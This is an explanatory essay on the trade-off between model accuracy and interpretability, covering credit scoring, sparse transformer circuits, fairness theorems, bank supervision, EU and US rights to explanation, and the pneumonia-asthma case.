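actual error = lowest error in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

The extra error is usually larger for flexible models, because they can fit chance patterns in the records. Suppose the lowest possible error is 20% in F and 21% in G.

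| Past loans | Flexible model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% + 5% = 25% | 21% + 1% = 22% |
| 500,000 | 20% + 0.1% = 20.1% | 21% + 0% = 21% |

With these invented figures, a small lender would make fewer mistakes with the interpretable model, and a large one would make slightly more.

A restriction helps most when it reflects something true. For example, a bank could require that a model's estimate of the chance of repayment never fall as income rises, which would stop the model from learning a dip at £30,500 from a handful of unlucky borrowers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research on improving both the predictions and the interpretability of credit models by constraining their internal logic during training.

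### The Rashomon set

Rudin's argument relies on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the lowest error is 20% and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes all models with an error of 21% or less.

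A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose a bank could build 1,000 different small decision trees, and each has a 1% chance of being in the set. If the chances are independent, at least one tree is almost certain to be in it. If each tree instead has a one in 100,000 chance, the probability that at least one is in the set falls to about 1%.

This is only a rough guide, because simple models aren't scattered at random. But the Rashomon set must contain a simple model if two conditions hold. First, every model in F has a simple model within a given distance of it, measured by how much their outputs differ. Second, the Rashomon set includes some model along with every model within that distance of it.

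The set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on future redundancies, illnesses and divorces, which no model can determine from an application form. Once a model has captured what the form does reveal, making it more complex improves its predictions little.

Equally accurate models can still reach different decisions about the same person. Two models that each misjudge 20% of applicants could disagree about as many as 40% of them if they never misjudge the same applicant. A bank that replaces a neural network with an equally accurate points table may therefore change who gets a loan.

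### Evidence from tables of data

Bell and colleagues compared two types of interpretable model with two types of black-box model on two public-policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that their schools could give them extra help. The other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect first. The interpretable and black-box models performed similarly on general measures such as overall accuracy.

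The black-box models had higher precision among the top 25%. For a school that can tutor 100 of its 400 students, this is the proportion of the 100 students ranked most at risk who would fail. Bell and colleagues note that public agencies typically work under limits like this, so the loss from using an interpretable model affects who gets help. Comparing only overall accuracy would not have shown this loss.

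They also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better than the black boxes. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular student or house, and pick out the input that mattered most to an output. Scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, though the best scores on both tasks came from people working with black boxes. People who saw a decision tree often chose the input at the top of the diagram, whether or not it mattered most. These results weaken the case for giving up accuracy to get a readable model. However, nobody had to find a fault in a model, which is where being able to read every rule should help most.

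Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared newer generalised additive models with common black-box models on benchmark datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. The newer models can let the points for income follow a curve, perhaps rising steeply up to £30,000 and then levelling off, instead of adding the same number for each extra £1,000. Staff can still read the curve from a graph. The finding means that a model can be both accurate and readable, though it doesn't mean that the readable model is the most accurate on every dataset.

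Much of what governments and lenders do uses tabular data. Bell and colleagues found that at least 75% of about 80 public-policy projects listed by the organisation Data Science for Social Good used such data. For these problems, a developer can fit both a good interpretable model and a black box and measure the difference, which is more reliable than assuming that there is or isn't a trade-off.

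### Images and text

Tabular data suits interpretable models partly because each column already means something to people. In a photograph of a mole, each input is the brightness or colour of one pixel, and moving the camera a few millimetres changes nearly all of them. A points table that scored individual pixels would be easy to read but very poor at finding cancer. A dermatologist could measure the mole's width and asymmetry and score those instead, but would then be doing the hardest part of the work.

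Words pose a similar problem, because what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Language models handle this with transformers, neural networks that can use earlier words when processing each word. Each connection in the network has a numerical strength called a weight. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are in use, and a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

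Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to end quoted text, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, leaving what is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

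Some circuits were small enough to follow step by step. One model's circuit chooses the closing quotation mark in Python, which accepts single or double marks around text but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. An early neuron detects that quoted text has begun, and another distinguishes between the two kinds of mark. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and the network can perform the task almost perfectly using only these.

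Reading a circuit also exposed a weakness in one model, which had to close a list with one bracket or two depending on whether it was nested inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model detected nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Tests that contained only short lists would not have revealed the problem.

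The sparse models with readable circuits, though, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it more readable but less capable. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. That is far fewer than the 175 billion weights in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

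Gao and colleagues at OpenAI think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and using them to learn what to look for in larger models. Even that would take a lot of researchers' time as well as computing power. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

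Some later work from 2026 is more encouraging about how much performance is lost. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once instead of how many weights the network had. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, but only eight could be active at each step. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had another language model describe what a neuron responded to, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

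The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match that dense model's performance. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, within the range they tested, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep performance the same. They see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models, since other designs already add neurons without a proportional increase in computation. But nobody can tell from a five-layer model of children's stories whether the relation holds for a model that writes software or answers legal questions.

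*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, sparse-weight models still take substantially more computing to train and are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A rule allowing only interpretable language models would therefore exclude almost everything people now use language models for. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable is a less drastic option, though it also has drawbacks.

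### When a simpler score is less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a score can itself harm a disadvantaged group, even though people often defend interpretable models as fairer because an auditor can see which inputs they use.

In their setting, a selector ranks applicants by score and accepts them from the top down until the places are filled. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, where quality for a lender could be the chance of repaying. Equity is the proportion of accepted applicants who belong to the disadvantaged group. A simple score groups applicants into cells based on only some of the facts about them, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average quality. Decision trees and rules that drop some of the variables both work this way.

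The proof depends on these assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference to an applicant's quality once all the other facts are known.
- The better a combination of facts is, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it.
- Every combination of facts occurs in both groups.
- Different sets of applicants don't have the same average quality by coincidence.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half of them from each group, and only two facts matter.

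| Steady income | Clean payment record | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 200 | 80 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 120 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 60% | 100 | 120 |
| No | No | 30% | 80 | 220 |

The lender can make 240 loans. To keep its score simple, it looks only at income. The 480 people with a steady income all get the same score, so the lender chooses 240 of them at random. The next table compares this method with three alternatives.

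| How the lender ranks applicants | Loans repaid | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Income, but disadvantaged people with both good facts come first | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Income and group | 85.6% | 0% |
| Income and payment record | 95.0% | 28.6% |

The second ranking is better than the first for both the lender and the disadvantaged group. It moves to the front 80 reliable borrowers whom the income-only score had grouped with less reliable people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that every simple score can be improved in this way. Some more complex score does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and does better on both for some number of places.

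The third ranking illustrates their second theorem. A lender that knew both facts would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it ignores payment records, group helps predict repayment, because 85.6% of advantaged people with a steady income repay, compared with 82.5% of disadvantaged people. A lender that cares only about repayment then has a reason to prefer the advantaged group, and in this example it would make all 240 loans to that group. The theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, any simplification that ignores group creates this incentive.

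Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention a possible real case, in which some places in the United States barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew. One interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the record they could no longer see. Agarwal proved a result similar to the first theorem for classifiers, which sort people into categories instead of ranking them. There too, a more complex model can improve on any simple one in both fairness and accuracy.

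Complex models are not always fairer. In the example, the lender that uses both facts and ignores group gets the most loans repaid but makes fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would with income alone. The ranking that improves both repayment and lending to that group takes group membership into account, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could be defined by something selectors already consider, such as where people live, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition. In some cases, every improvement also requires treating identical applicants differently, for instance by lottery.

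The second assumption is also demanding, since it requires more than the disadvantaged group being worse off on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where the group is worse off on average, yet one simple score can't be improved. They leave open whether the result extends to linear models, which add up weighted inputs as many points tables do. The theorem also assumes that every applicant's true quality is known, so a lender with few records might not be able to find the better score, even though it exists.

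### What bank supervisors could allow

A rule can exclude a better model even if it doesn't explicitly require interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from Dutch regulators about the requirement that a bank's capital models give "plausible and intuitive" results. An AI model's estimate of credit exposure can be counter-intuitive yet more accurate than a traditional model's. Supervisors also expect banks to check riskier models more intensively, and opacity tends to raise a model's risk rating. The demand for explanation is therefore greatest for the models hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

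Some supervisors are less strict than the central bank of the United Arab Emirates about suppliers' models that a bank doesn't fully understand. US guidance on these models lets banks rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs respond to changes in inputs, and Japan's allows validation based on the best available information. Some authorities also recognise that banks may be using AI to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to do this for credit risk.

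Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write in a personal capacity and not for the BIS, argue that supervisors should acknowledge the trade-off. They would set the required level of explanation by the risk of each use, with the highest level where a bank must explain decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could be costly. A bank that chose a complex model over a simpler one would have to justify it, for example by showing how much better it performed in various scenarios. This would test Rudin's claim case by case, since a bank that found no real improvement would have no reason to use the black box. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have also observed that complex models don't always predict better.

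If the complex model were clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard, but only if the model fell just slightly short of it and the bank had other safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, human oversight, and frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, some of them run by outsiders. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions, and for high-impact uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly. Most of these measures improve verification or limit the damage from a failure. They wouldn't give a refused applicant the reasons for the decision, so the bank would still have to meet any legal right to reasons in some other way.

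They are more cautious about models that determine a bank's capital, because a bank benefits when its own model makes its loans look safe. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below what a standard formula would give. Suppose the formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million. Under the 72.5% floor in the current Basel rules, the bank would need €72.5 million, and an 85% floor would raise this to €85 million. The floor protects depositors if the model underestimates risk, even if nobody can explain the model, but it also reduces what the bank gains by building a better one.

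### What finance professionals say

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly in Europe. They asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use it. Some were willing to give up a little performance for a model they could explain.

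Two interviewees from one bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a less strict position: the European Banking Authority recognises that banks may use machine learning for regulatory capital and suggests that they avoid unnecessary complexity. If banks believe the rules are stricter than they are, they may rule out complex models that a supervisor would accept. Evite and colleagues also cite earlier research in which banks worried that more complex models would take a long time to approve, which can discourage banks from using them even where they are legal.

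Another interviewee described a black-box credit model at a bank in Asia that used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The bank expanded its credit card base by 40% while staying within its risk limits. The developers used SHAP charts to present the model, but the business staff couldn't follow the charts because they were used to regression coefficients. The interviewee had to translate the charts into simple descriptions of how each input affected the score.

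The interviews record what people said about their own work, and Evite and colleagues drew no statistical conclusions from the rankings. The Asian bank's success shows that an opaque model can be valuable, but the interviewee did not compare it with an interpretable model using the same data. Much of the improvement may have come from the new information about customers, which a generalised additive model could also have used.

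## Reasons owed to people affected by a decision

If a bank owes reasons to an applicant it turns down, it can't meet that obligation by showing that its model does better in tests. The explanation is for the applicant's benefit, even if it doesn't make the model's predictions more accurate. This argument for explainability applies only to systems used to make decisions about people.

### Vredenburgh's argument

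*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of scores from a complex, proprietary model. They could not find anyone to explain the scores. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

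Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably object to the burdens it imposes.

1. Some institutions have great power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders and employers.
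2. These people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
3. An institution that denies them this ability is neither legitimate nor fair.
4. Complicated rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
5. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
6. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
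7. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Premise 3 is most convincing for punishment, since a state can hardly justify punishing people for breaking rules they had no chance to learn. It is less convincing for a refused loan, since refusal is not a punishment and a bank has some freedom to choose its customers. For cases like this, Vredenburgh appeals to fair competition. An applicant whose broker knows what lenders look for can prepare a stronger application than an equally reliable borrower who has to guess.

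One objection to premise 5 is that evidence of unfairness may be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. His father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint, although no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the rating meant. Someone who loses a job offer over her credit score is also unlikely to know that the employer used it to judge trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor guide to trustworthiness. The case supports free legal help at least as strongly as it supports explanations, and Vredenburgh wants people to have both.

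She defends a right to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for the rule, so that people can criticise the rule or show that someone misapplied it. A causal explanation describes what generally produces the result the rule rewards, such as the habits that make borrowers more likely to repay, so that people can plan. Neither explanation requires the bank to reconstruct how its network calculated 62% for one applicant.

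### Cost, gaming and individual cases

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about the cost of explanations. A bank can describe its general rules cheaply, but many applicants would find the description of little use. An explanation tailored to each applicant would be more useful, but the bank would have to collect extensive data about people and document its decisions in detail. She proposes combining general rules with free experts who help people apply them. Welfare caseworkers already do this kind of work. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, people denied for "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. Vredenburgh argues that the experts would be affordable because they mainly need to know how the institution works. She gives no figures, though, and an adviser for every refused borrower would cost far more than a printed notice.

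Simple rules may also misdescribe a complex model, as unfaithful post-hoc methods do. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. Vredenburgh would ban opaque procedures only for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to, and only if those people cannot learn how to meet the rules. When a high-stakes decision distributes other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, provided that competitors understand the criteria equally well. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, so her view might rule out the bank's network.

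Applicants who know the criteria may game them. If a bank revealed that its model favours people who often open its app, applicants would open the app more often without becoming more likely to repay. Vredenburgh replies that explanations should describe the real causes of repayment instead of the proxies a model uses. If lower debts make people more likely to repay, an applicant who reduces her debts has become a better borrower, and the bank has no reason to complain. But this works only if the model responds to those causes. If it relies mostly on app visits, she could reduce her debts and be turned down again.

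Critics also doubt that knowing a system's general rules can help someone contest an individual decision. Vredenburgh answers with the example of an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by averaging each person's annual income across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. The algorithm would assign her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights and could demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own notices.

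This was possible because the rule itself was wrong. If the rule is sound but a clerk has typed £3,000 instead of £30,000, the applicant can find the mistake only by seeing the figures the bank used for her. Vredenburgh accepts that lenders may owe more personalised explanations in societies where poorer people depend on credit for opportunities such as education.

Other philosophers reject the right more broadly. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the reasons people want, and recommends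 judging the systems by their outcomes.

The rarity of wrong decisions is, by itself, a weak objection to giving people reasons. Courts tell every defendant the charge, even if wrongful prosecutions are rare, partly because nobody knows in advance which prosecutions are wrongful. The claim that there are better ways than explanations to correct mistakes is harder to answer. If an independent reviewer would correct more of a bank's mistakes than applicants could find with explanations, applicants would need explanations mainly to plan their next application.

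### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

An explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it or obtain a different one. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls these understanding, contestability and recourse. A refused applicant can have any one of them without the others.

The applicant with an estimate of 62% fell below the 75% cut-off. SHAP attributed most of her shortfall from the average to income, and smaller shares to a missed payment and her debt. If the explanation is faithful, she now understands roughly what counted against her.

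To contest the refusal, she needs something she can check against the facts or the law. Suppose her bank statements show that she made the allegedly missed payment on time. She asks the bank to correct the record and run the model again. The new estimate is 68%, and the bank still refuses her.

To get the loan, she needs to know what she can change to raise 68% to 75%. The bank could run the model on altered versions of her application, and might find that paying off £7,000 of debt would be enough. She could not have worked this out from SHAP's figures. But if the bank had told her at the start only how much debt to pay off, she might have got the loan without discovering the error in her record.

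Some people want flexibility that no explanation provides. Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States on hypothetical cases, including credit scoring. Participants saw AI as a decision-maker that applies rigid criteria. The researchers developed the idea of "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. A loan applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital might accept both the record and the rule and still want an exception. If the bank gave her a reason, she would know what to bring up, but someone there would need the authority to override the score.

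### When a true counterfactual doesn't help

Counterfactual explanations help with recourse only when the person affected can act on them. Górski gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. This may be true, but the applicant can't act on it, whereas they could follow advice to cancel some credit cards. The explanation is still useful for contesting the decision, because it shows that the model uses age, which the law may forbid.

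Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 is more practical, but that is only true of the model in use on the day of the refusal. By the time she earns that much, the bank may have retrained the model or raised the cut-off. If she had to change jobs to earn more, the model might also penalise her for having a new employer. The bank would have to promise to honour the counterfactual for it to be reliable advice.

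A lender can also use a true counterfactual to conceal an unlawful reason. Suppose its points table gives one point for every £1,000 of income and illegally deducts eight points from women. A woman scores 55 points but needs 60 for a loan. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man, because she would have scored 63. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and the lender chooses which one to mention.

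The applicant is unlikely to discover the deduction from her own case, but someone who compared many applicants could find it. Vredenburgh describes a similar approach in US employment law. If an employer hires members of a protected group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate, regulators treat the gap as evidence of discrimination, and the employer must justify its procedure.

### What the law requires

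Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only a recital, which is not binding in itself, explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision, so lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to one.

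The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score and other information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

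The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. A company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual could therefore satisfy the law despite the weaknesses described above. But a plausible story unrelated to the calculation would not, because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied".

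Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further details as a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company making this claim must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses it. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret. An applicant may still have to trust an official's judgement that the explanation she received matches the model.

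Górski reports that under the Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, an outside agency's credit scoring can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. This limits a bank's ability to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer confirm every score.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review. EU countries had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret them. Górski finds it unclear what the right covers, since "logic" could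 mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of equations.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if they consider that a decision relying on a high-risk AI system harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing an AI ranking.

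It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. An annotated edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the official text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not amend it. The article therefore seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the GDPR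 or the Consumer Credit Directive.

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. If they relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to tell the applicant, who can obtain the report and dispute errors in it. The official commentary on the reasons requirement doesn't oblige lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short.

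| Law | Help with understanding | Help with contesting | Help with changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | procedure and principles actually applied | human intervention and a right to contest | no general duty to advise |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | explanation of the assessment | review of the assessment and decision | no general duty to advise |
| AI Act, Article 86 | system's role and main elements of the decision | no review of its own | no general duty to advise |
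| US credit notices | principal reasons for refusal | right to dispute errors in a credit report | no general duty to advise |

All four help an applicant understand a decision, and most help her contest it. But a lender can comply with any of them without telling her what she could realistically do to get the loan.

### Justification in place of technical explanation

Górski supports a broad right to explanation but thinks technical explanations fail to fulfil it. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a bank gives customers numerical weights they can't use. He cites research in which prospective users were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. In one case, lawyers were shown text with the most influential parts highlighted and found this way of presenting reasons alien. Borrowers may well find a chart of weights just as puzzling, although research on lawyers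 is only indirect evidence of that.

Górski's alternative uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. A judge's ruling sets out facts, law and argument but does not describe the judge's mood or brain activity. A judge who consults an expert witness can't justify the ruling just by saying that the expert decided. In Górski's view, a bank likewise can't justify its decision just by citing a credit score, and should connect the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions.

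For example, the bank might tell the applicant that repayments would be £400 a month, that she has £350 a month left after rent and existing debts, and that its lending policy forbids loans customers can't afford. She can check the figures and dispute the policy. She can also compare these reasons with the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate financial information about the consumer.

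Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also argue that people subject to an AI system's decisions need more than a description of how it works. In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly includes the steps an organisation took to make its decisions fair, its system safe and the effects on people acceptable.

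However, if the network refused the applicant because of her postcode and staff then found a problem with her budget, she could fix the budget and be refused again. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical methods, with logical rules as a check. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. A bank that could generate a persuasive defence of any refusal could also more easily hide the real reason.

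The bank could reduce this problem by treating its stated reasons as binding. It would refuse the applicant only if those reasons were sufficient by themselves, and it would refuse everyone else they applied to. The network's calculations would then matter much less, because the bank could not refuse her for a reason it was unwilling to state and apply to others.

### The fallacy of inscrutability

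Institutions sometimes say they can't explain a decision because nobody understands the model. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that this excuse confuses how a tool works with the choices of the people who use it. If a bank uses a neural network for lending, someone there decided it was suitable and had some grounds for thinking so. The bank can always explain those grounds, even if it can't trace a particular output through millions of weights.

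Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. One is to examine its design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they tested whether the system met its purpose. The other is to measure its effects. Journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. They found that, among people who were not rearrested, it had wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. Whoever chose that requirement can be asked to defend it.

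A bank could similarly be asked why its model uses a particular input. Kroll imagines a model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may well correlate with income. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review should reject the model. Kroll calls it malpractice when an institution that hasn't done this kind of work uses a system that harms people, and does not accept the system's complexity as an excuse.

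He also opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. He thinks such a right neglects effects on groups, often fails to make particular decisions understandable, and does not change the balance of power between people and institutions. The case of the woman who lost eight points for her sex illustrates the first problem, since an audit of the lender's decisions would help her more than the lender's explanation did.

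Kroll's argument is stronger about what institutions could disclose than about what applicants can find out. He concedes that the people who need information about a system's design generally can't get it, and that disclosure achieves little if the authorities don't act on it. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may not have the information either, though it still chose to buy the model. If the bank wrongly records one of an applicant's payments as missed, she needs to see her own record to find the error, because even a complete account of the system's purpose, design and effects would not reveal it.

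## Understanding a model in order to oversee it

A bank's model also has overseers, who must consider future applicants as well as those it has already turned down. McDermid and colleagues say overseers include regulators who approve a system, investigators who try to prevent a second accident, and insurers, who sometimes set stricter standards than regulators. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who oppose explaining opaque models to users, want developers to keep studying how those models work.

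The argument for letting overseers see how a model works is that, in use, the model will meet cases that no test included. An overseer who knows how the model reaches its outputs can predict some of what it will do in those cases, and may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. On this argument, even a model with an excellent record needs to be partly understandable to someone. This reasoning directly opposes the argument from tested performance, and two medical examples show where it is strong and where it is weaker.

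### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

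Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without. This was true in the records because doctors had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

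The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

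Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, using a generalised additive model that also included a few pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. The model again showed the asthma pattern, along with two patterns the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death. The graph for heart rate looked odd because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled it had apparently entered normal readings as zero.

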